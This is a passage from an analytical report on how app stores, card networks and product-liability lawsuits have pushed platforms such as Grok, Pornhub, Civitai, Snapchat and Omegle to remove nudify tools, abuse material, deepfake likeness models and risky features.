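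Gangwar reports that Apple told Wired the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them, and that the developers changed the content afterwards. That reasonably explains why review missed them, but not why nobody at Apple noticed for a year even though the advertisements were explicit and linked directly to the stores.

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that the stores may be less vigilant because they earn money from these apps. This isn't very convincing for the smaller apps. If the stores kept 30% of the $117 million in the January study, they made about $35 million from 64 apps over the apps' lifetimes, and most of that probably came from ordinary use. The cost of testing thousands of image apps, and of arguing with honest developers whose apps fail, probably deters companies of this size more than the lost commission does.

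A press report changes this calculation by giving the company a list of apps that someone has already tested. Removing them then takes almost no work, and leaving them up is embarrassing. The report also makes it harder for the company to plead ignorance in court. According to InternetUA, Chiu cited the January and April studies in his letters and argued that Apple and Google had been warned for almost a year about processing payments for illegal purchases. He gave the companies 28 days to get in touch and mentioned possible civil penalties.

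The public record probably exaggerates the role of the press. A store that rejects a nudify app, or removes one after a user's complaint, has little reason to announce it. Google says it regularly takes preventive steps of its own. Without figures from the companies, outsiders can't tell what share of removals began with a journalist or a campaign group.

Apple also changed its rules after an outside enquiry. It published new guidelines on 16 October (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*), three days after the Tech Transparency Project had asked it to comment on the third study. Few companies rewrite their rules in three days, so Apple may already have been preparing the changes, but the enquiry could have affected when it published them.

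Apple's new App Store rules have two main parts (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). Apps' duty to moderate content now explicitly covers non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including images made with AI, and developers must actively prevent it as well as remove it. A separate rule bans apps from revealing a hidden function after approval, and a developer who breaks it can lose their account as well as the app.

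Tsai points out that Apple had already banned nudify apps and hidden features, and argues that App Review can only punish such deception after the fact. He is probably right about apps that hide features, because a clearer rule won't deter an operator who lies to reviewers. The duty to prevent NCII could matter more for ordinary face-swap apps. Their developers could previously say they had never meant the app for nudes, but now they have to stop users from making them. The rule's effect will depend largely on whether Apple's reviewers start uploading test pictures.

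### Large apps and small ones

The app stores have generally been more patient with the large apps in these cases. In January they removed dozens of little-known apps within days of a report, while Apple kept Grok and threatened only in private to remove it. In 2019 Apple had also threatened to remove Facebook, over the trafficking of domestic workers through the service, but left it in the store.

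Money is a more plausible reason for Apple and Google to be cautious with Grok than with small apps. Grok's app earned an estimated $29 million in April 2026. If that was after 30% fees, Apple and Google kept about $12 million. At that rate, they would earn as much from Grok in three months as they could have earned from all 64 apps in the January study over those apps' lifetimes.

App stores have other reasons to treat a large app differently. Removing Grok would affect millions of people who use it for ordinary work, and a large company has engineers who can add a safeguard quickly. Negotiation had some effect, since Grok's app refused the researchers' undressing requests a few months later. Sherman, who objected in December that both stores still carried Grok, would presumably answer that people suffered harm during the talks.

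Tumblr's removal shows that size doesn't guarantee protection. The material there was CSAM, and Apple may have found it easier to act on a clear crime than on bikini pictures. Small developers don't always lose their apps, either. Apple warned some of them in January, and a lawyer for the face-swap app Reface says Google investigated the app after the first study and found that it complied with all the store's policies.

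A small developer in a dispute may have much less chance to put things right. Shoemaker described an AI photo app whose developer lost their account over alleged manipulative or misleading behaviour. He wrote that Apple's notice named no app, version or date, so the developer couldn't tell what to fix. When he worked at Apple, a separate fraud team made these decisions, but since about mid-2026 he has seen App Review make them itself, with no sign that anyone else checks. He no longer works there, so he may mainly see the developers' side. If he is right, stricter enforcement against nudify apps will also put some honest developers out of business, while a company as large as xAI can expect a discussion before Apple acts.

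## Card networks and Pornhub, 2020

Apple negotiated with xAI over Grok and kept the app on sale. By contrast, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments for Pornhub in December 2020, six days after a newspaper column about the site, even though it was one of the ten most-visited websites in the world by one ranking.

### How the networks control merchants

When someone pays a website by card, the site's payment processor sends the payment request to the acquiring bank, or acquirer, which handles the site's card sales. The card network then passes the request to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses it. The network deals mainly with the banks, and it controls websites by holding each acquirer responsible for its merchants.

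Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures* (2025), Mastercard can open a case on a tip from the police, a cardholder or a campaign group. If it finds a violation, it notifies the merchant's bank (the acquirer), which normally has five business days to reply, or two if the case came from a government body. The bank must explain how it has responded to the problem and hand over the merchant's contract and up to a year of sales figures. Mastercard can charge the bank penalties, and a bank that drops the merchant may have to add it to a list that other acquirers check before they take on a merchant.

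Besides crime, the rules forbid anything that, in Mastercard's opinion, may damage its reputation. Visa has a similar programme, and both networks fine acquirers for activity that poses a reputational risk, according to *Mastercard and Visa Rules*, a guide from the compliance company LegitScript. A network can therefore act within days of a newspaper story. An acquirer has little reason to resist, because it earns fees from one website but needs the network for all its card business.

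Mastercard puts adult websites in a special category, along with gambling and tobacco sellers. The banks that serve these businesses must register them and meet additional requirements.

### Ten days in December

PayPal had stopped serving Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, in November 2019, and campaigners had been asking the card networks to do the same. *The Children of Pornhub*, a New York Times column (Kristof, 2020), then described videos of rape and child abuse on the site, which had 3.5 billion visits a month. According to Tubefilter (2020), the newspaper found that two searches for terms suggesting children each returned more than 100,000 videos, "too many" of which involved minors.

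Pornhub called the claim that it allowed such material "irresponsible and flagrantly untrue", according to the Associated Press' *Mastercard, Visa investigate Pornhub business relationship* (2020). It also pointed out that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British group that finds and reports CSAM, had reported only 118 incidents on the site. That number covers only one organisation's reports, so it is a poor guide to how much abuse the site contained.

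| December 2020 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | The New York Times publishes the column |
| 5–6 | Mastercard and then Visa say they are investigating |
| 8 | Pornhub stops uploads from unverified users and bans most downloads |
| 10 | Mastercard ends the use of its cards on Pornhub, and Visa suspends the use of its own |
| 14 | Pornhub removes all existing videos from unverified uploaders |

Mastercard said its investigation had confirmed unlawful content on Pornhub. Visa stopped allowing charges on the site before finishing its inquiry, according to the Associated Press's *Visa, Mastercard won't allow charges for services on Pornhub* (2020).

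Pornhub's first changes left existing videos up. In a statement reproduced in *Pornhub Announces Major Changes to Policies* (2020), a post by the performers' union APAG, the company limited uploads to business partners and members of its programme for paid models. It planned to let other people upload again in 2021 once they had proved their identity. Four days after the card decision, it took down every older video from an unverified account.

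That order of events is good evidence that the networks caused the mass removal. It came ten days after the column, and Pornhub had not announced one in the first six days. The networks may also have influenced the earlier changes, because both had announced investigations before Pornhub made those changes. But Pornhub had hired a law firm in April to review its controls, so it may already have been planning some of them.

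In *Asymmetric content moderation in search markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) collected video counts from archived copies of Pornhub and its two largest rivals.

| Site | 9 December 2020 | 16 December 2020 | 20 June 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pornhub | 13.77 million | 2.90 million | 3.28 million |
| XVideos | 9.75 million | 9.74 million | 9.75 million |
| XNXX | 8.81 million | 8.83 million | 8.67 million |

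Pornhub's video library shrank by 79% in a week. Press counts differ because the total kept changing during the removal. BuzzFeed News reported a fall from 13.5 million videos on Sunday night to 2.9 million by Monday afternoon, while Components' *What content did Pornhub remove?* gives 4.7 million after two days.

Nobody has published how many of the removed videos showed abuse. Pornhub removed them because it didn't know who had uploaded them, and many must have been lawful. Verifying the uploader doesn't prove that everyone in a video agreed to appear, though it makes an abuser easier to trace.

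### Why an advertising business gave way

Most people watched Pornhub for free, and advertising brought in over half of MindGeek's revenue, according to a lawsuit by Serena Fleites, who had appeared in abuse videos on the site as a child. The company might therefore seem able to survive losing card payments.

But MindGeek also sold subscriptions, and it owned paid sites featuring professional performers. Its free videos helped advertise those sites. Some advertisers paid by card too, through TrafficJunky, MindGeek's advertising company. Fleites's lawyers cite former employees who said MindGeek constantly worried about Visa cutting it off.

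A rough calculation shows why removing the videos made business sense. Plaintiffs' lawyers put MindGeek's 2018 revenue at $460 million, according to BNN Bloomberg. If half of that came from advertising, and advertising income fell in line with traffic, which Madio and colleagues later estimated had dropped by 41%, the removal would have cost about $94 million a year. The other $230 million would have come largely from customers who needed a way to pay. Under the earlier decision rule, removing the videos was worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing that income by more than about 41 percentage points. The true cost was probably higher, because fewer free viewers meant fewer people seeing advertisements for the paid sites, but keeping the videos also put some of the advertising income at risk.

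Visa had only suspended payments, so MindGeek could also hope to get them back. Visa kept payments on Pornhub itself suspended, but later restored them for the paid sites with professional performers and, according to the lawsuit, for advertising on all of MindGeek's sites.

Fortune (2022) reported that the investor Bill Ackman, a critic of the card networks, said a lasting cut-off of MindGeek "would have bankrupted them". That is plausible for the company as a whole, but Pornhub survived without Visa and Mastercard.

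### Where the viewers went

In a 2025 working paper, Madio and colleagues compared daily visits to 48 adult video sites in eight countries with visits to several hundred other websites, such as news and entertainment sites. This helps to filter out changes that affected the whole internet, such as Christmas or pandemic lockdowns. They found that visits to MindGeek's sites fell by 41% within a month. Over six months, visits to its mainstream rivals rose by 10% and visits to small, less regulated sites rose by 55%.

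The small sites grew fastest partly because they started from a low base. In slides from January 2025, the researchers estimated that these sites had gained 6 to 7 million visits a day and the mainstream rivals 27 to 43 million, while MindGeek had lost 25 to 28 million. Both groups' combined gain is larger than MindGeek's loss, so traffic moving from MindGeek can't explain all of it unless the same people began visiting several sites. In the working paper, the researchers claim only that competitors absorbed "much of" the lost traffic.

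The 41% fall is among the best available measures of how many users a company can lose by removing risky material. It doesn't measure demand for abuse, since the removal also took down lawful amateur videos and probably many pirated clips. The column appeared only days before the removal, so the study can't easily separate any viewers who left Pornhub in disgust from those who left to look for the missing videos.

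The two biggest rivals' libraries hardly changed in size, so the videos do not seem to have moved there. They may have moved to smaller sites, whose libraries the researchers did not count. More viewers reached those sites through search engines and link directories, and Pornhub responded by filing more copyright complaints to remove rivals' pages from search results.

In 2024, the European Union designated XNXX, a rival of Pornhub, a "very large online platform", which gave it extra legal duties. The researchers attribute the designation to the visitors XNXX gained after Pornhub's purge.

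### Mastercard's rules for adult sites

In April 2021 Mastercard added to its existing requirements for adult sites that took its cards. Verdeschi (2021), in *Protecting our network, protecting you*, announced that acquirers would have to certify that each site

- documents the age and identity of everyone who uploads or appears in a video, and has clear, documented consent;
- reviews material before publishing it;
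- resolves complaints about illegal or non-consensual material within seven business days;
- lets anyone who appears in a video ask for its removal.

The rules took effect on 15 October 2021 and applied to subscription sites and fan platforms as well as free video sites, according to AdultBizLaw's *Mastercard's New Rules* (2021). The *Mastercard Impact Report* from the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade group, explains that sites also had to monitor live broadcasts in real time.

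The consent requirement addresses the main weakness in Pornhub's own reforms, under which the company checked the uploader but not necessarily the other people in the video. How well review before publication works depends on the reviewers. In December 2020 Pornhub said an extensive team of moderators already checked every upload by hand. The lawsuit alleges that Pornhub never had more than about 30 moderators and that they earned bonuses for approving more videos.

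### Fleites v. MindGeek

Fleites was 13 in 2014 when her boyfriend pressured her into making a sexual video and posted it on Pornhub. The title gave her age, and the video had 400,000 views by the time she found it. She says MindGeek took weeks to remove it, that other users then re-uploaded it, and that one of these copies reached 2.7 million views while MindGeek earned money from the ads. Her lawyers also allege that MindGeek kept the titles and tags of removed abuse videos online so that people searching for them would still land on Pornhub, which then suggested similar videos.

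She sued MindGeek and Visa in June 2021. Visa argued that it had no say in how MindGeek ran its websites. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Visa's Motion to Dismiss* (2022), Judge Cormac Carney rejected that argument because MindGeek had removed 80% of its videos after Visa suspended payments in December 2020. He wrote that "Visa quite literally did force MindGeek to operate differently".

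Carney had to assume that Fleites's allegations were true. He dismissed the claim that Visa itself had illegally benefited from sex trafficking but let her pursue the claim that it had conspired with MindGeek. His reasoning gives card networks an incentive not to use their power over websites, because if they use it effectively, a victim can later cite that as proof that they could have acted earlier.

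Six days after the ruling, both networks suspended TrafficJunky. In *We do not tolerate the use of our network for illegal activity*, Visa's chief executive, Kelly (2022), disagreed with Carney but said the decision had created "new uncertainty" about advertising payments. Mastercard (2022) said the ruling had revealed advertising revenue "outside of our view" that appeared to fund Pornhub indirectly. Mastercard must have known that Pornhub sold advertisements, since Kristof's column had reported almost three billion a day, but it may not have realised that some advertisers were paying with its cards. Either way, a pre-trial ruling against one network led both to cut off payments they had allowed for more than a year.

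In September 2025 another judge, Wesley Hsu, dismissed all the claims against Visa, according to the law firm Buchalter's summary, *Fleites v. Visa Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs then rewrote their complaint to allege that Visa had agreed to help MindGeek make the illegal material less visible. On 9 July 2026 Hsu ruled that this was enough for the federal trafficking conspiracy claim to continue. He wrote that, if the allegation is true, Visa "provided business advice to that merchant on how it might avoid regulatory scrutiny", as quoted in Riverfront Times' *Visa Must Stay in the Pornhub Lawsuit*. He permanently dismissed a separate claim of civil conspiracy but kept one under California's unfair competition law, Payments Dive reported. Visa also faces 14 related cases, and no court has yet decided whether it did anything wrong.

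Prosecutors and regulators took years longer than the card networks. When Pornhub purged its library, 40 women were already suing it over videos from GirlsDoPorn, a production company, according to Axios' *Pornhub's video purge poses a legal riddle* (2020). MindGeek got new owners in 2023 and was renamed Aylo. That December it reached a deferred prosecution agreement with US federal prosecutors over money it had received from GirlsDoPorn, whose operators had trafficked women. In September 2025 Aylo agreed to pay $5 million to settle allegations by the Federal Trade Commission and Utah that it had misled the public about its efforts against CSAM and NCII.

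### Objections from performers and civil-liberties groups

Performers who had broken no rules lost income within days. One woman had used free clips on Pornhub to find customers for the webcam shows and custom videos she sold through the site, according to The Logic's *Sex workers suffer the fallout from MindGeek's controversies*. Others told Components that Pornhub kept disabling videos that followed its rules. One described emailing the company, getting the videos back and then losing them again.

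The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Mastercard's New Policy Violates Sex Workers' Rights* argues that Mastercard's later rules make lawful adult sites too hard to run. It gives the example of OnlyFans, where a million creators could each upload a video on the same day. If each check took five minutes, the site would need about 10,400 people working eight-hour shifts. But few creators upload every day, and if one in ten did, about 1,000 reviewers would be enough, which would be expensive but possible for a large platform. A small site with few uploads would need fewer reviewers, but it would still have to pay for identity checks and legal records out of much lower income.

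An ACLU (2023) complaint about Mastercard's policy cites research in which more than 60% of adult-industry workers had lost a bank account or access to a financial tool because of their work. This shows why performers fear that banks will refuse them altogether to avoid the work of checking them, though it doesn't show how much of the problem Mastercard's rules caused.

Performers also have little chance to appeal. Mastercard's appeals process is for people who want a video taken down, and its investigators deal with the acquirer. A performer whose lawful video is removed has no contract with Mastercard or the acquirer and can usually complain only to the website.

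Supporters of the rules reply that victims had even less power before. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (2021), which campaigns against pornography, praised Mastercard for listening to survivors and setting a standard for the payment industry. In answer to the free-speech objection, Kelly said that Visa does not make "moral judgments on legal purchases" and that it still allowed payments for MindGeek's professional adult sites.

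His answer is only partly convincing, because both networks also penalise banks over merchants that could hurt a network's reputation, and lawful material can do that if enough people object to it. A clear consent rule protects victims and lets sites know what they must do, but under a reputation rule a network can give in to whichever campaign is loudest.

*Sex Drugs and Rock Roll* (2023), a law review article, describes payment companies making these decisions after Congress's attempts to deal with illegal sexual content had failed. Lawsuits may now push them to be stricter. Riverfront Times warns that the 2026 ruling gives payment companies another reason to avoid adult content, and that small independent creators would suffer most. The risk is real, but the claim that survived concerns special help for one company that Visa allegedly knew was hosting abuse. Processing payments for a performer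 who has documented everyone's consent is very different.

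## Card processing and Civitai, 2025

In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, came under payment pressure similar to what Pornhub had faced. Pornhub could delete videos from its own servers, but by the time Civitai came under pressure, people had copied many of the targeted files to their own computers.

### What Civitai hosts

Civitai started in 2022 as a community project with 40 or 50 models. It had 100,000 registered users in January 2023 and a million three months later, according to Multiplatform.ai's *Civitai*. By November it had 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to TechCrunch's *Andreessen Horowitz backs Civitai, a generative AI content marketplace* (2023). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $5.1 million investment that valued the company at $20 million.

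The models are open, so anyone can download one and run it at home, where no company can filter the results. Most of the files on Civitai are add-ons that work only with a complete model. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) counted 221,304 add-ons and 9,948 complete models in January 2025. A common type of add-on, the LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation"), lets a general model reproduce a particular person, object or style.

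An image model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Ordinary retraining changes a whole table, W. A LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model uses W + BA. If W is 1,000 by 1,000, it contains a million numbers. If B is 1,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 1,000, together they contain 16,000, or 1.6% as many. A LoRA is therefore quick to make and easy to copy. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that making one that reproduces a person's likeness takes a minimum of about 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

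People can also make images on Civitai's own site and pay in Buzz, a currency that costs $1 per 1,000. In late 2023 Civitai introduced bounties, which let a user offer Buzz for a model or picture that other users compete to supply. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty targeting a person with no significant public presence online.

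### How much activity involved real people

Hawkins's team collected every Civitai model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity", almost all of which produced photorealistic likenesses of real people. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total since November 2022. Some of the people were barely famous, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Wagner and Cetinic instead counted add-ons with a "person of interest" flag in the site's data and found 33,804, or 15% of the total. The two counts are close, but both miss unlabelled models.

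Hawkins's team labelled 15,349 models by hand to see whom they depicted, leaving out rarely used ones. The models belonged to two popular families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and came from Civitai and Hugging Face, a general host for AI models. Of these, 2,083 depicted a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. About 12% of the 2,083 had names that suggested sexual content, mostly because the person was an adult performer.

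Of all the "Celebrity" models, 14.5% were tagged "sexy" and well under 1% were tagged "nude" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). These tags probably understate how often people used the models to make sexual images. Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people on its site, so creators had good reason not to advertise that use.

The hand-labelled sample also gives some idea of how much of Civitai's activity depended on these models, though it covers only LoRAs with at least 250 downloads.

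| Model family on Civitai | Share of LoRAs that copied a real person | Share of downloads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux | 35% | 21% |

In both families, the average likeness model had fewer downloads than the average LoRA. Together, likeness models accounted for about 12% of downloads in the sample. That substantial share was growing, since 44% of the Flux LoRAs uploaded in December 2024 copied real people. But these figures don't show how many users would have left if the likeness models had been unavailable.

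Bounties for real people were less common. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 for real people, 289 of them for women. Only 24 of the 323 were openly sexual, but this is probably an undercount. OpenAI's models refused to process the most explicit pictures, so the researchers searched only the titles and descriptions of those bounties. An innocent-looking request can also produce a LoRA that someone later uses to make nudes.

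Users paid only about $27,000 for all the bounties, sexual or not, over more than 15 months, although some also paid each other unofficially. Tips for the "Celebrity" models totalled roughly $1,500. Civitai probably valued these models more for bringing in people who might then buy Buzz to make images. It also ranked the creators of celebrity models on a leaderboard.

### Safeguards before the payment dispute

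Press reports had already led Civitai to add safeguards. 404 Media found that executives at OctoML, the company that ran Civitai's image generator, had said some of the images it made for the site might count as CSAM. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Civitai then blocked prompts that combined celebrities with sexual content and added a measure to protect children, and OctoML added its own filter.

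These safeguards applied only to pictures made on Civitai's site. Someone could still download a model of an actress and make the same picture on their own computer. Civitai's rules allowed such models as long as the sample images beside them weren't suggestive.

Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that they continued. Some were still on the site when the researchers wrote up their study in January 2026, though a few may have been old pages that nobody had removed. Civitai had also been adding a notice to bounties for real people, saying that only non-sexual images were allowed. The notice appeared on 86% of the non-sexual requests but only 58% of the sexual ones.

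Civitai enforced some rules much better. It said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models designed for making CSAM, and Hawkins's team found none built to produce photorealistic images of children. Models of celebrities would have been easier to find, since tens of thousands were tagged as such.

### What the processors wanted

Civitai (2025) later described an ultimatum from its payment processors that January: "Remove NSFW entirely or lose the ability to process payments." Complying would have meant giving up most of what people posted. According to Wagner and Cetinic, the share of newly posted images rated NSFW had risen from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

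Civitai tried smaller concessions first. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes the first round of new rules, and Civitai's posts give the dates of the later steps.

| 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| January | Processors demand the removal of all NSFW content |
| Spring | Civitai bans depictions of incest, self-harm and some fetishes, stops creators earning from real people's likenesses and makes that content harder to find |
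| 20 May | Civitai announces that card payments will stop on the 23rd |
| 22 May | The card processor leaves a day early, and Civitai bans all models and images of real people |
| October | Civitai starts taking cards again, on a separate site without sexual content |

Civitai already knew its processor was leaving when it banned likeness models. It meant the ban to attract a replacement. Its *Policy Update* (2025) calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says the company had to finish the removals that week.

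The post also cites the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed, and the EU's AI Act. The payment talks explain the one-week deadline much better than these laws do, though the laws may have made payment companies more nervous. Civitai had lost its processor, but it also had some motive to blame outsiders for a rule its users disliked.

The earlier concessions hadn't been enough to keep that processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai said the concessions had "opened some doors", but that the processors still considered the site outside their comfort zone. By its account, they objected mainly to user-made sexual content, even when it was lawful. Removing likeness models therefore did little to reduce the risk of losing card payments while the lawful pornography stayed. Under the earlier decision rule, Civitai did not have a strong financial reason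 to ban likeness models until possible new partners required it.

Civitai chose to keep the pornography and give up the models of real people. That was probably the better result for the people those models depicted, but it wasn't what the processors originally asked for.

### Getting by without cards

Civitai urged customers to buy annual memberships before the cut-off, then turned to cryptocurrency, bank transfers and gift cards. The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September. Losing card payments must have caused much of this drop, because paying suddenly became harder. But Civitai banned likeness models in the same week, and Wagner and Cetinic mention restrictions on access from the UK that year, so it isn't possible to tell from the drop how many customers had come for models of real people. Civitai's lost revenue can't be worked out from it either,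 since the remaining buyers may have spent more or less.

Civitai said in May that it had "months of runway", and it survived. The site where it resumed card payments in October had its own version of Buzz. To satisfy the card processor, Civitai also stopped people from using free Buzz to make sexual images on its main site. They now needed a type of Buzz that they had to buy, or earn from other users who had bought it. This change probably reduced casual use, and Civitai said it would also deter people from testing its safety systems for free.

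In April 2026 Civitai moved its sexual content to a separate address that takes only cryptocurrency, according to Sogni, a competitor with an interest in making Civitai look unstable. Civitai's own updates, collected in Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), confirm that there are two sites. Since November 2026, creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site, though both sites share its files and download count. Civitai checks listings on the card-funded site for mature content, but a model with a harmless listing there may use the same file that the other site offers for making sexual images.

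### Where the models went

Civitai told users that uploaders would have access to their likeness models for "a short period of time" before it removed them. Users had already begun organising on Discord, a chat service, to save copies, according to a 404 Media extract on Slashdot. They later put more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the copies found on Hugging Face were at most about a tenth of those deleted. The 50,000 figure is plausible because Hawkins's team counted over 34,000 at the end of 2024, when people were adding almost 2,400 a month.

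Hugging Face's rules were stricter than Civitai's had been, because they already banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. But the company relies on reports from users, and Wagner and Cetinic note that models can remain there in obscured or fragmented forms. Hugging Face did not comment to 404 Media.

Other users and creators moved to Tensor.Art, a site much like Civitai. 404 Media (2025) reported that in July Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, also under pressure from payment processors. It also switched off a feature for importing models. Payment companies can put the same pressure on each commercial site that users move to, as long as the site needs to take cards. They have less influence over volunteers who store files for free.

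Model developers can also apply pressure. From 31 July 2025, Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, banned sexually explicit uses of its models. In response, Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its image generator, according to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). The new terms did not affect older open models, and a developer has little ability to check how people use copies on their own computers.

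### What deletion can still prevent

Nobody can recall the copies from those 14.9 million downloads, and each one can be used to make any number of pictures. Civitai's ban came too late to remove the risk to the women whose likenesses are in those files, most of whom are performers or other public figures.

The ban may do more to protect people nobody had made a model of yet. A LoRA of one actress doesn't help much in making pictures of another, so an archive from May 2025 doesn't include models of people who become targets later. Before the ban, a user could look up a new celebrity on a popular site and often find a finished model. Now someone has to make one or search less familiar places. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to hamper the trade significantly, "at least temporarily".

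The supply of likeness models seems to have depended on a fairly small group. Only 2,804 users had uploaded the "Celebrity" models, and one of them uploaded 975. If the most active creators stopped because they had lost their audience and tips, the supply of new models would fall sharply, even though anyone with a good computer could take their place. But these creators may instead have moved to private groups, which could not be observed in any of these studies.

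The ban also matters less if people no longer need a likeness model. Nudify sites, some of which run on open models, need only a single photo. One of the 30 most downloaded add-ons in Wagner and Cetinic's study referred to nudifying in its name and had 363,000 downloads. An add-on like this doesn't have to copy any particular person, so a ban on likenesses could fail to cover it.

No study has measured whether people made fewer fakes after Civitai's ban. A simple before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret, because MrDeepfakes closed and the Take It Down Act became law in the same month as the ban.

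Civitai is still adding ways to order custom models. In November 2026 it launched a service that lets users hire a creator to make a LoRA, with the site holding the payment until the user accepts the work. Civitai bans models of real people, which should rule out the worst requests, but it enforced its earlier ban on bounties for them poorly. To enforce the ban here, it would have to check the training pictures as well as the wording of each order, because a customer who wants a model of a classmate has no reason to say so.

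## Liability for product design: Snapchat, Omegle and Backpage

Card networks pressured Pornhub and Civitai without having to prove anything in court. But a victim who sues an American website often loses before anyone examines the evidence, because Section 230 gives the site immunity.

### What Section 230 protects

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, when the internet was young. Under it, courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the western US, breaks this into three conditions. A company is immune when

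- it provides an "interactive computer service", which includes almost any website or app;
- the claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker;
- the information at issue came from somebody else.

If a forum user posts a lie about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the forum, because all three conditions hold. If the forum's owner wrote the lie, the last condition fails and the neighbour can sue the owner.

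Immunity is valuable even to a company that would win at trial, because a judge can dismiss a case on that ground at the start, before the company has spent years on it or handed over internal documents. A plaintiff who overcomes the immunity defense must still prove the rest of the case.

A design claim tries to avoid Section 230 immunity by treating the company as a manufacturer. Manufacturers must take reasonable care not to sell dangerous products, regardless of what their customers write or post. To win, the plaintiff must show that the design's foreseeable harm outweighed the product's usefulness and that the design caused the injury.

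### Snapchat's speed filter

On the evening of 28 May 2017, a car carrying three young men reached 123 miles an hour on a road in Wisconsin. It hit a tree and burst into flames, killing all three. Shortly before the crash, one passenger had opened Snapchat, a photo-messaging app, and used a filter that added their speed to a picture. Snapchat also awarded trophies without telling users how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would win one.

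The parents of two of the young men sued Snap, Snapchat's maker. They argued that the filter and the mysterious rewards together encouraged young people to speed. They also alleged that Snap had warning from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. A trial judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived it on 4 May 2021.

The appeals judges found that Snap did not meet two of the three conditions for immunity. The parents were not treating Snap as a publisher, because Snap could have made its product safer without changing anything its users posted. The claim also did not depend on other people's information, since Snap itself had built the filter and the reward system. The parents said that the picture harmed nobody and that the danger was the speeding. Their claim would have been the same if the passenger had never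 sent the picture.

The judges also said the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing the young men pictures of their friends speeding, even if those pictures had encouraged them to speed, because the friends had made the pictures.

Goldman (2021), in *The Ninth Circuit’s Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat’s Speed Filter*, thought the most likely reading of the ruling was a narrow one, under which Section 230 still applies when a design defect leads users to produce harmful content. He expected the parents to lose because the appeals court had not decided whether the filter caused the crash, and a driver may speed for many reasons.

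Snap removed the filter in June, about six weeks after the ruling. A spokeswoman said it was "barely used", according to GPB's *Snapchat Ends 'Speed Filter' That Critics Say Encouraged Reckless Driving*, a report from NPR. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Snap had kept the filter for eight years. Under the earlier decision rule, a feature that adds almost no users is worth removing if it carries even a small risk of liability. Snap had known about that risk since at least 2018, when a Georgia appeals court refused it immunity over the same filter.

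The ruling probably affected the timing, though NPR had been asking Snap about the filter for several weeks. Snap had already made the filter less prominent, added a warning and stopped people from sharing driving speeds above 35 miles an hour. That cap may have prevented more crashes than the removal did, because it took away the reason to drive at 100. It may also be why so few people still used the filter. Snap didn't accept blame, and in the week it began removing the filter, it asked the trial court to dismiss the case for lack of causation.

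### Omegle's random pairing

Omegle paired strangers at random for text or video chat. *What the Omegle Shutdown Means for Section 230* (Jurecic and Pompilio, 2023) reports that its monthly visits rose from about 34 million in January 2020 to 70.6 million three years later. Users did not have to register or prove their age. For some years, the site's terms allowed children aged 13 and over to use it with a parent's supervision.

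In 2014 Omegle paired an 11-year-old girl, whom court papers call A.M., with a man in his late thirties. He persuaded her to give him her contact details, and for three years he forced her to send him sexual images. He also made her return to Omegle to find other girls. A Canadian court sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison.

A.M. sued Omegle in 2021. She had to identify something the company could have done differently without policing what its users said, so she challenged its pairing of users. On 13 July 2022, Judge Michael Mosman of the District of Oregon let her design claims proceed in *A.M. v. Omegle.com, LLC* (2022). He reasoned that Omegle could have avoided matching children with adults, and that it made each match "before any content is exchanged" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Tech’s Online Content Shield Dented by Product Liability Claims*).

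Omegle replied that A.M. was trying to hold it responsible for a user's crimes. Goldman agreed that Section 230 should have applied, telling Bloomberg Law that the harm came from communication between users. His objection is stronger here than in Snap's case, because a speeding car is dangerous even if nobody sends a picture, while the man could not have abused A.M. through Omegle without communicating with her. But Omegle paired them without the man searching for her or picking her profile from a list, and it is hard to describe that pairing as publishing.

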